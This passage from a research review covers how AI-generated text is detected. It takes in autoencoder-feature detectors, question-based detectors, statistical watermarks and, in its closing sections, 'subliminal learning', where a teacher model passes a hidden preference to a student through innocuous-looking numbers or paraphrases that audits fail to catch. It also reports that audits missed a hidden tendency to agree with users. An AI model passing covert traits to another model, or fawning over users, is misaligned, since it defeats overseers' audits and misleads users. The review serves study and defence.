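| 4645 | Long, lively stories made of common phrases, with no clear point | Confident claims, even about speculation | Keywords on diabetes |

Kuznetsov and colleagues regard the first two methods as complementary, because one uses extreme cases and the other uses moderate changes. That may be right, but a reader looking for "complex sentences" would look for something quite different from a reader looking for "misplaced symbols". The researchers did not test how well any of the descriptions predicted a feature's activity, so we can't tell which description is more accurate.

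Some features also responded to flaws in the data. Human texts in COLING often have a space before a comma, or a comma at the start of a line, probably as a result of file processing. Two of the best features for recognising text from the GPT and Bloom models were sensitive to these oddities.

### Rebuilding a detector from described features

Dugan and colleagues added the missing test of the descriptions and trained autoencoders on a detector itself. Their method has four stages:

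1. They fine-tune Gemma 2 to label texts as human or AI.
2. They train sparse autoencoders on the resulting detector's states at four layers, with 16,384 features per layer.
3. A language model describes each feature in at most 20 words, and the program keeps the features whose descriptions score at least 0.7.
4. They fit a simple classifier that adds up the weighted features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

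For each text, the program records only each feature's highest value, so a cue that appears once can count as much as one that appears ten times. A reader can therefore check these features more easily than word frequencies, which require counting.

The team built three versions. The first applies ready-made autoencoders to Gemma 2 without fine-tuning either. The second also leaves Gemma 2 unchanged but tunes the autoencoders on the states that COLING's training texts produce in it. The third follows all four stages and is the only one that analyzes a network trained to detect AI text.

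The table shows results on the test set of COLING, which was assembled for a competition run by Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test texts come from different sources than the training texts and include English-exam essays and peer reviews. "Described features" are those that passed the 0.7 threshold. The linguistic baseline uses more than 930 features, such as punctuation marks, parts of speech and transition words, all of which already have names.

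| Detector | F1, all features | F1, described features | AUROC, all features | AUROC, described features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gemma 2, ready-made autoencoders | 88.9 | 80.9 | 0.942 | 0.882 |
| Plain Gemma 2, tuned autoencoders | 92.2 | 92.2 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Fine-tuned detector, with autoencoders | 76.1 | 75.4 | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| Fine-tuned detector alone | 75.2 | – | 0.856 | – |
| Linguistic baseline | – | 72.0 | – | 0.777 |

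Dugan and colleagues do not say which kind of F1 they report. The "F1" scores they list for the competition's baseline are actually accuracies, and the baseline's macro-F1 on the test set was 1.5 points lower. Their F1 scores may therefore not be comparable with the macro-F1 scores in other studies, but the AUROC scores show much the same pattern.

### How much signal the descriptions miss

With the ready-made autoencoders, dropping the poorly described features lowered F1 by eight points and cut the share of AI texts caught at a 5% false positive rate from 81.8% to 61.3%. On its own, this would suggest that much of the signal is hard to describe in words.

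The tuned autoencoders split the states of the same network, but dropping their poorly described features left F1 unchanged and the share of AI texts caught at about 89%. Information that had no good description with the ready-made autoencoders could apparently be described with the tuned ones. The loss with the ready-made autoencoders is therefore due more to those autoencoders than to AI text. The pattern was similar but weaker on the RAID benchmark, where the loss was 2.5 points with the ready-made autoencoders and 0.1 with the tuned ones.

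The dropped features may still have contained useful information. Dugan and colleagues fitted a new classifier after removing them, and it could make up for a lost feature by relying on a described one that carries similar information. The result shows that described features are enough to reach this accuracy, but not that every useful feature has a good description.

The fine-tuned detector provides the most direct evidence on whether an opaque detector's features can be described. On COLING's development set, which resembles the detector's training data, the detector had an F1 of 98.0, close to the 96.8 of the version restricted to described features. But at a 5% false positive rate, the restricted version missed 3.3% of AI texts, while the original missed 1.1%. About a third of the extra misses appeared before any features were dropped, so they came from the autoencoders or the simpler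 classifier. The rest came from removing the poorly described features.

The detector and the version of it described in words both did badly on the test set. The described version had the same strengths as the detector and the same weakness on unfamiliar text.

Plain Gemma 2 with tuned autoencoders beat the fine-tuned detector there by 17 points. The same system did equally well with all its features, so the advantage seems to come from using a network that had not been fine-tuned on one collection of AI text, rather than from the descriptions. Dugan and colleagues suggest that plain Gemma 2 had learned features of AI text during its original training, which fits the success of Quaremba's probes on plain Llama.

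The comparison lacks a linear probe on plain Gemma 2's own states, tested on the same texts. The fine-tuned detector is a poor substitute because it is weak on this test set for other reasons. The tuned autoencoders failed to reproduce 11–15% of the variation in the network's states, depending on the layer. Any signal in that part was lost before the features were described, and a probe would show whether the loss mattered.

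The linguistic baseline, which uses only features that people can describe, scored 20 points below the tuned autoencoders. This gap does not show that the remaining signal is impossible to describe, because a list of features drawn up in advance, even a long one, can leave out some that matter.

### What the features respond to

Dugan and colleagues also trained detectors on peer reviews for machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of these detectors, including the linguistic baseline, were close to perfect. The most influential features show why the task was so easy. The table gives the number of reviews in which each feature was active, out of 106,413 human reviews in the training data and the same number from each of two AI models.

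| Description of the feature | Human reviews | AI reviews | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 | Llama 3.1 |
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 | GPT-4o |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 | GPT-4o |
| "Seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 | Human |
| "See" when pointing to another passage | 42,744 | 755 | Human |
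| A closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 | Human |

A reader who knew this list could check most of a review in a minute. Many of the features concern formatting, and some researchers would exclude those as accidents of the data. Dugan and colleagues reply that a formatting habit is fair evidence if a model shows it in every context. They add that descriptions at least let the person running a detector decide case by case whether to use a feature.

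The general detectors show why that decision is needed. With the tuned autoencoders, the strongest sign of human writing among the best-described features was a comma after a line break, the same flaw that Kuznetsov and colleagues had traced to file preparation. Another strong sign was "URL_0", a placeholder for a web address. These cues are easy to describe, but they have nothing to do with how people write. They probably contributed little to the high score on the test set, whose texts came from other sources. The ready-made autoencoders relied more on subject matter, such as web-page code and software licences.

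### Removing one feature at a time

If a feature's description is accurate, removing what it describes from a text should change the detector's score by a predictable amount. Dugan and colleagues tested this on 500 human and 500 AI texts from each dataset. They calculated each feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording the change in the score. Then they had a language model read the feature's description and rewrite the text to remove only that feature, and measured how much the score actually changed.

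For described features, the rank correlation between importance and the actual change was 0.80–0.81 on peer reviews but only 0.41–0.62 on COLING, where the ready-made autoencoders had the lowest figure. The most common features of those autoencoders on COLING were punctuation marks and sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning. With the tuned autoencoders, a rewrite changed the targeted feature by only 37% of its usual strength on average, and other active features by 14%. The correlation on COLING is therefore weak partly because the edits failed, not because the descriptions were false.

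Description scores predicted how well the edits worked. For the detector trained to recognise GPT-4o's peer reviews, the correlation was 0.78 for the quarter of features with the lowest scores above the threshold and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. But the scores apply only to the short description, while the rewriting model also received keywords and a three-sentence explanation. Rewriting whole documents in a further test suggested that the lists of features were fairly complete, though Dugan and colleagues do not consider this proof.

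### Descriptions that leave out a condition

Dugan and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that its descriptions tend to be too broad. They give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, a model will probably describe the feature as "the word Tom". That description will get a perfect score, because the test snippets come from the same data and contain no counterexample.

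To see how common this is, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the features' real activity. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect. The others matched varying amounts of text in which the feature was inactive. The check was informal, but it means the counts for a feature such as "thorough" may not be counts of the word. If the feature responds only to certain uses of "thorough", the word will appear in more human reviews than the table's count.

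Other descriptions are too vague for anyone to use when checking a page, so they do not turn their features into nameable cues. One that scored 0.86 is "words or phrases involving abstract concepts or situational descriptions in formal or narrative text". The highlighting may explain the high score, since a model can often tell a meaningful phrase from a randomly chosen word even with a poor description.

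A description can also be too narrow. The tuned autoencoders have a feature described as phrases AI models use when declining personal questions, with a score of 0.859. In one of the paper's examples, it was active on "Please note that" in an AI-written analysis of a newborn's blood tests. It contributed 2.10 of the 2.14 total, which the classifier converted into an 89% probability that the text was AI-written. Without that feature, the probability would have been about 51%. Someone contesting the verdict would be wrongly told that the text resembles a refusal to answer a personal question.

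These errors matter because the classifier never uses the descriptions. It adds up the network's feature values, which include the effect of any condition that a description leaves out. The F1 of 92.2 therefore measures how well the features work, and a person or language model using only the descriptions might do worse. Researchers could test this by turning the descriptions of the features that the classifier uses into questions, having a language model answer them about texts with nothing highlighted, and training a new classifier on the answers.

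## What the gap between question-based and opaque detectors shows

If researchers ran that test and the classifier trained on answers scored lower than the network, the gap could have several causes, most of which have nothing to do with the limits of language. Its size alone would not show how much of what the network detects is impossible to put into words.

### What answers leave out

Let Y be the source of a text (human or AI), X the text itself and Q the list of answers to questions about it. Mutual information, I(Y;X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Whoever answers the questions sees only the text, so the answers cannot contain more information about the source than the text does:

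I(Y;Q) ≤ I(Y;X)

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. The amount lost is

I(Y;X) − I(Y;Q) = I(Y;X|Q)

The right-hand side is the information about the source that someone could still get from the text after learning all the answers. It can be zero even if the answers leave out nearly everything in the text, as long as they include all the evidence about its source.

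If a collection has 50 AI stories and 50 human ones, and the full text of a story always shows whether AI or a human wrote it, then the text supplies 1 bit of information, which removes all the uncertainty. If the answer to a single question is "yes" for 40 of the AI stories and 10 of the human ones, then either answer gives one source a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The answer therefore supplies 0.28 bits and loses the other 0.72 bits available in the text. A detector that relies on this answer alone is right 80% of the time, 20 percentage points below a perfect one.

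Those 20 points are a real loss, but they come from asking only one question. A longer list could also include questions asking for the first word, the second word and so on to the end. The answers would reproduce the whole text, so a neural network trained on them could match any opaque detector, but the result wouldn't be readable. The inequality therefore can't show that a signal is beyond description. It is more useful to measure how much of the signal a fairly short list of questions can recover with a simple rule for combining the answers.

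### Why a detector with less information can win

The inequality describes an ideal observer who knows all the true probabilities. Real detectors have limited computing power and limited training data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information available to an observer who can use only a certain family V of prediction rules:

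usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise, −log f(Y|X), that any rule f in the family achieves when predicting the source from the text. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise when predicting the source without the text.

The paper's main example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so in the classical sense it contains as much information as the original. An ordinary reader can't use that information until someone decrypts the message. Processing can therefore increase usable information even though it cannot add information. Answering questions about a text can similarly make its information usable to a simple classifier. A rule that only adds up weighted numbers can do little with the raw characters of a 5,000-word story, but much more with the answer to "are there any subplots?"

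A detector also has to learn its rule from examples. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The limit is higher for more complex families of rules, and halving it typically takes four times as many examples. A large network can fit chance patterns in a small training set more easily than a classifier with 30 inputs can.

The measured gap can reverse when the test texts come from a new source. For example, an opaque detector might learn to look for a space before each comma because the human files in its training data happen to have one. It might then score 99% on similar files and 60% on files without the extra spaces, while a question-based detector, which never receives the spacing, scores 90% and 85%. The opaque detector would lead by 9 points on familiar texts and trail by 25 on new ones. The new texts still contain at least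 as much information as the answers about them, but the opaque detector learned to use the wrong part of it. A similar effect may explain why El Attar and colleagues' linguistic features had a higher macro-F1 than a neural network on unfamiliar material.

When a question-based detector is less accurate than an opaque one, the opaque detector is using something useful that the answers, or the classifier that uses them, missed. Further tests are needed to identify it.

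### Causes of a gap and how to test for them

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the list lacks a useful question, which can be tested by adding more. In StoryScope, the detector built from questions about fiction, macro-F1 rose from 84.8 with 30 questions to 91.1 with 101, 93.2 with 257 and 96.0 with all 304. The score was still rising at the end, so the list was probably incomplete. The kind of question mattered more than the number. Going from 101 to 257 questions about narrative added 2.1 points, while 47 further questions, nearly all about style, added 2.8. Texts that only the opaque detector labels correctly are a good place to look for new questions.

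The answers may also be wrong. If the true answer to a question is "yes" for 80% of AI stories and 20% of human ones, and a model gets one answer in ten wrong at random, the observed shares are 74% and 26%. The accuracy of a detector using only that question drops from 80% to 74%. Researchers can test for this by having a better model or a person answer the same questions again, then retraining the classifier. Russell and colleagues tried a version of this on a small set of stories by letting Gemini 3 Flash reason at length before answering. Detection improved by only about 0.45%, so hasty answers were probably not the main problem. However, about 5% of the answers were still missing even when the model handled one aspect of a story at a time. The human check covered only 240 answers, far too few to train a second classifier.

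Answers to a detector's questions can be correct but too coarse to separate human from AI text. One StoryScope question asks how much of a story is dialogue, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.95 for human stories and 2.70 for AI ones. A program could instead measure the percentage of words inside quotation marks. Suppose that dialogue makes up 36% of human stories and 30% of AI stories on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each group. Labeling stories above 33% as human would then classify 84% of the stories correctly. But if every story between 20% and 40% gets the same rating, only 9% of the human stories and almost none of the AI ones get a higher rating, and accuracy falls to about 55%. Replacing ratings with counts wherever possible, and retraining the detector, shows how much of the gap comes from rounding.

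A weak final classifier can miss useful information in the answers, for instance if two cues matter only in combination and the classifier can only add them up. Fitting a more flexible classifier to the same answers would address this. Russell and colleagues compared linear classifiers, random forests and XGBoost on 600 stories and chose XGBoost because it consistently performed best. Training a neural network on the answers would be a further check.

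These causes all concern the questions, but the opaque detector may also gain an unfair advantage from traces of how someone assembled the collection. To test for this, researchers can standardise line breaks, quotation marks and headings, remove leftovers such as page numbers, and retrain both detectors. They can also keep only the suspected shortcut and hide everything else. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) did this with a well-known collection of sentence pairs, in which a model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. It kept only the words that the two sentences shared, which should hardly matter. Those words alone gave a neural network 0.289 bits of usable information, compared with 0.969 bits from the full sentences.

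After these corrections, something may remain. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to measure it, which amounts to estimating I(Y;X|Q) for a particular family of models. Applied to AI text, it would take three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the source from the answers alone.
2. Train another model of the same kind on the answers together with the text.
3. Subtract the second model's average surprise from the first's, using texts that neither has seen.

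A result near zero means that, given the answers, models of this kind can get nothing more from the text. Zhang and colleagues treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero. In one of their examples, tweets labelled for hate speech supplied 0.649 bits and a list of offensive words alone supplied 0.563, so the list accounted for most but not all of the usable signal. Russell and colleagues do not report such a test for their questions.

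Even a larger gap would show only that this list of questions misses something that another list might capture. Similarly, Dugan and colleagues could discard poorly described features with almost no loss in performance, but only after tuning their autoencoders.

### StoryScope's missing 3.9 points

With all 304 questions, StoryScope's macro-F1 was 3.9 points below that of ModernBERT, the opaque network. Results from two other detectors in the same experiment show what kind of information the questions did not capture. The table gives the difference between each detector's macro-F1 and ModernBERT's.

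| Detector | Points below ModernBERT, human or AI | Points below ModernBERT, which of six sources |
|---|---|---|
| 39 style questions | 14.1 | 39.4 |
| All 304 questions | 3.9 | 22.5 |
| Frequencies of 5,000 words and word pairs | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 144 stylometric features | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The 144 stylometric features recover 3.8 points of the 3.9-point gap, or 97%. When the task is to name the source, they recover 22.3 of 22.5 points, or 99%. Most of these features are simple to define. The appendix to Russell and colleagues' paper lists 100 that are frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of". Others measure vocabulary and readability.

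Each of these could be the answer to a plain-language question, such as "how many times per thousand words does 'of' appear?" Anyone could check the answer by counting, but hardly anyone could estimate it by reading. The gap between StoryScope's questions and ModernBERT is 3.9 points when a language model has to answer by reading, but it almost disappears when a program can count.

The first and last rows show the same thing when both sets of features describe style. Gemini's answers to 39 questions about features such as rhythm and figurative language scored 14 points lower than counted features did. The comparison is not exact, since there were more than three times as many counted features. But it suggests that the questions failed because they relied on impressions of style, when much of the signal was in small differences in frequency.

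These results suggest that the missing signal is more likely to be hard to judge by reading than impossible to name. However, the detectors' scores are too close to perfect to show which is better. The 0.1-point gap between the stylometric features and ModernBERT amounts to about five stories out of 8,262. ModernBERT might use additional cues that would matter only on harder texts. On the more varied material that El Attar and colleagues used for training, a neural network did outperform 284 linguistic features.

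The paper is also unclear about exactly what the 144 features are. Its main text lists character n-grams among them, which are short strings such as "ing" or "e, a", but its appendix does not. The frequency of such a string is well defined, but a reader learns little about the writing from it. The argument does not depend on these strings, because the frequencies of whole words and word pairs scored almost as well without them.

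A more serious doubt is that formatting, not writing, may have helped separate the two groups of stories. The human stories came from digitised books, which could contain scanning errors, running page headers or a publisher's style of quotation marks, while the AI stories came straight from the models. Such traces could have affected the results from ModernBERT, the word frequencies and the stylometric features, but would mostly not affect answers about plot and character. Russell and colleagues report checks for length, topic and memorised passages, but none for formatting. If formatting did help, the scores near 100 are too high, and the real gap between the questions and the best detector is smaller than 3.9 points. The success of the countable features would then also be weaker evidence about how people and models write.

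### A signal that needs a key

Researchers can compare this gap with cases in which a text is known to contain a signal that reading cannot reveal. A statistical watermark is the clearest, because its designers know exactly what they put in. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, propose the following procedure for each new token:

1. The program turns the previous token into a number, using a fixed formula.
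2. That number starts a random-number generator, which divides the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The program adds a constant to the model's raw score for every green token, then samples the next token as usual.

In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", if the token "for" puts "all" and "that" on the green list, adding 2 to their raw scores raises their combined probability from 0.52 to 0.89. After a different word, "all" might be on the red list. When one continuation is nearly certain, adding the constant hardly changes the probabilities, which preserves the quality of the text but leaves predictable passages almost unmarked.

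To test a text, someone who knows the formula recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens, G the number that are green and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose that 140 of 200 tokens are green, with half the vocabulary green at each step. An unmarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1, so z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. If the tokens were independent, an unmarked text would have this many green tokens about once in 130 million cases. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at a z of 4, which a 200-token text reaches with 129 green tokens. Their watermarked texts of that length had 159.5 on average, and the test caught 98.4% of them.

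The theoretical false positive rate is somewhat too low. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a green token each time, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false positives from the z-test than the formula predicts. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) finds that scores for unmarked text do not quite follow the expected bell curve.

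None of this helps a reader, because a word that is green in one place can be red in another, so there is no favourite word or phrase to look for. A detector built on answers to questions about the text's style or content would be close to guessing whether it has a watermark, and I(Y;X|Q) would be nearly as large as I(Y;X). The watermark resembles Xu and colleagues' encrypted message, with the list-making formula as the key.

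Yet the cue is easy to state as a question: is this word on the green list chosen by the word before it? Anyone with the key can answer that, so a signal can be described even when readers cannot see it at all. StoryScope's missing points also differ from a watermark, since counting ordinary words recovered almost all of them without a key.

Auditors therefore cannot rule out a watermark by asking questions about a text. A language model might examine the text closely and find nothing unusual, yet the text could still have a z of 5.7. Only a test with the right key can determine whether the watermark is present.

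### Preferences hidden in numbers

Nobody designs the signal in subliminal learning, which makes it a harder case. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire a trait from training data that has no apparent connection with it. Their experiment, as later studies describe it, went like this:

1. An instruction tells a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
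3. A program discards every reply that contains anything other than numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training.

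Attempts to find the preference by inspecting the numbers have failed. Cloud and colleagues found that language models shown the data could not identify the animal. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the data, had it propose instructions that might have produced them, and scored each attempt. The model named the right animal in none of 20 runs. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained to distinguish a biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones reached an AUROC of only 0.53.

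A figure this close to guessing could still reflect a real signal. If the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.53 puts their centres about 0.11 standard deviations apart. That gap is too small to help classify a single sequence, but if it is real and the sequences are independent, the average score over 10,000 of them would differ by more than ten standard errors. An auditor could then tell that one dataset was unusual, but not that it was connected to owls.

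Numbers offer few cues to ask about, so Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. Their teachers paraphrased statements about subjects such as software and microscopes. A language model rated how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. Students still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and eagles 11 points more often. The effect for dolphins was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins.

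A second language model rejected only 1–2% of the accepted paraphrases, and a search for overused words found little. The most suggestive was "wave", which appeared five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones. Of these experiments, this is the closest to auditing text by asking questions, and it did not detect the signal. The researchers read the rejected paraphrases and found only nine that softened or reversed an insult. But they did not have people rate the paraphrases in general, so subtle differences in meaning may have survived. The effect was also weak for two other animals and not significant for a fifth.

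Hu and colleagues nevertheless found a way to put the signal in the numbers into words. They reasoned that if an instruction shaped the data, the data should be most probable under a model that has received the same instruction. For any candidate instruction s, the model's average surprise at the data is

surprise(s) = constant + D(teacher‖model with s)

D measures how far the candidate's predictions are from the teacher's, and is zero when the two instructions are the same. Trying every possible sentence is impossible, so the SALVE method first adjusts a block of 128 artificial tokens to make the data as probable as possible. It then prompts the model to state those tokens as an ordinary instruction, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

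SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One of its instructions described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The average surprisal of the data was 0.516 with the model's default instruction, 0.437 with SALVE's instructions and 0.410 with the teacher's own.

Nobody has found the signal by reading, but SALVE can describe it. It describes where the numbers came from rather than a property that a reader could look for in them, so checking the description requires running the model and comparing probabilities. Even a description that passes this check may be too specific. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. These students named the cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The numbers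 seem to transmit the subject more reliably than the attitude towards it.

Other work has located the signal more precisely. Amjith and colleagues describe an earlier finding that the signal depends on rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares each token's probability under biased and neutral instructions, and finds that the five most affected tokens in a sequence account for about 70% of the total difference. An auditor could list those tokens, but they would still look like random digits.

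The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student, a common shortcut known as LoRA, and not when they trained all of the student's weights. It also largely vanished when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. This limits the practical danger, but the numbers can still contain a signal that a particular student fails to learn. Hu and colleagues recovered the animal even from datasets that hardly changed the students trained on them.

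An auditor who asks questions about each text in such a dataset would therefore pass it, and more questions about style or content would probably not help. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that tracing a trait back to individual training examples does not work reliably either. Examining the trained model is more promising. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student model by translating the changes in its weights into words. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) do not need to know in advance what kind of trait to look for. They train copies of a model on several datasets from one suspect teacher and look for the change that all the copies share. The teacher's preference leaves much the same trace in every copy, even though the datasets require different skills.

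However, no single check covers every case. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed a company's name from the training signal and found that students still learned to favour it, because the teacher had also raised the probability of related tokens. Scanning the trained model for unusually probable words could detect this. But none of the four audits that Madl tried detected a hidden tendency to agree with users.
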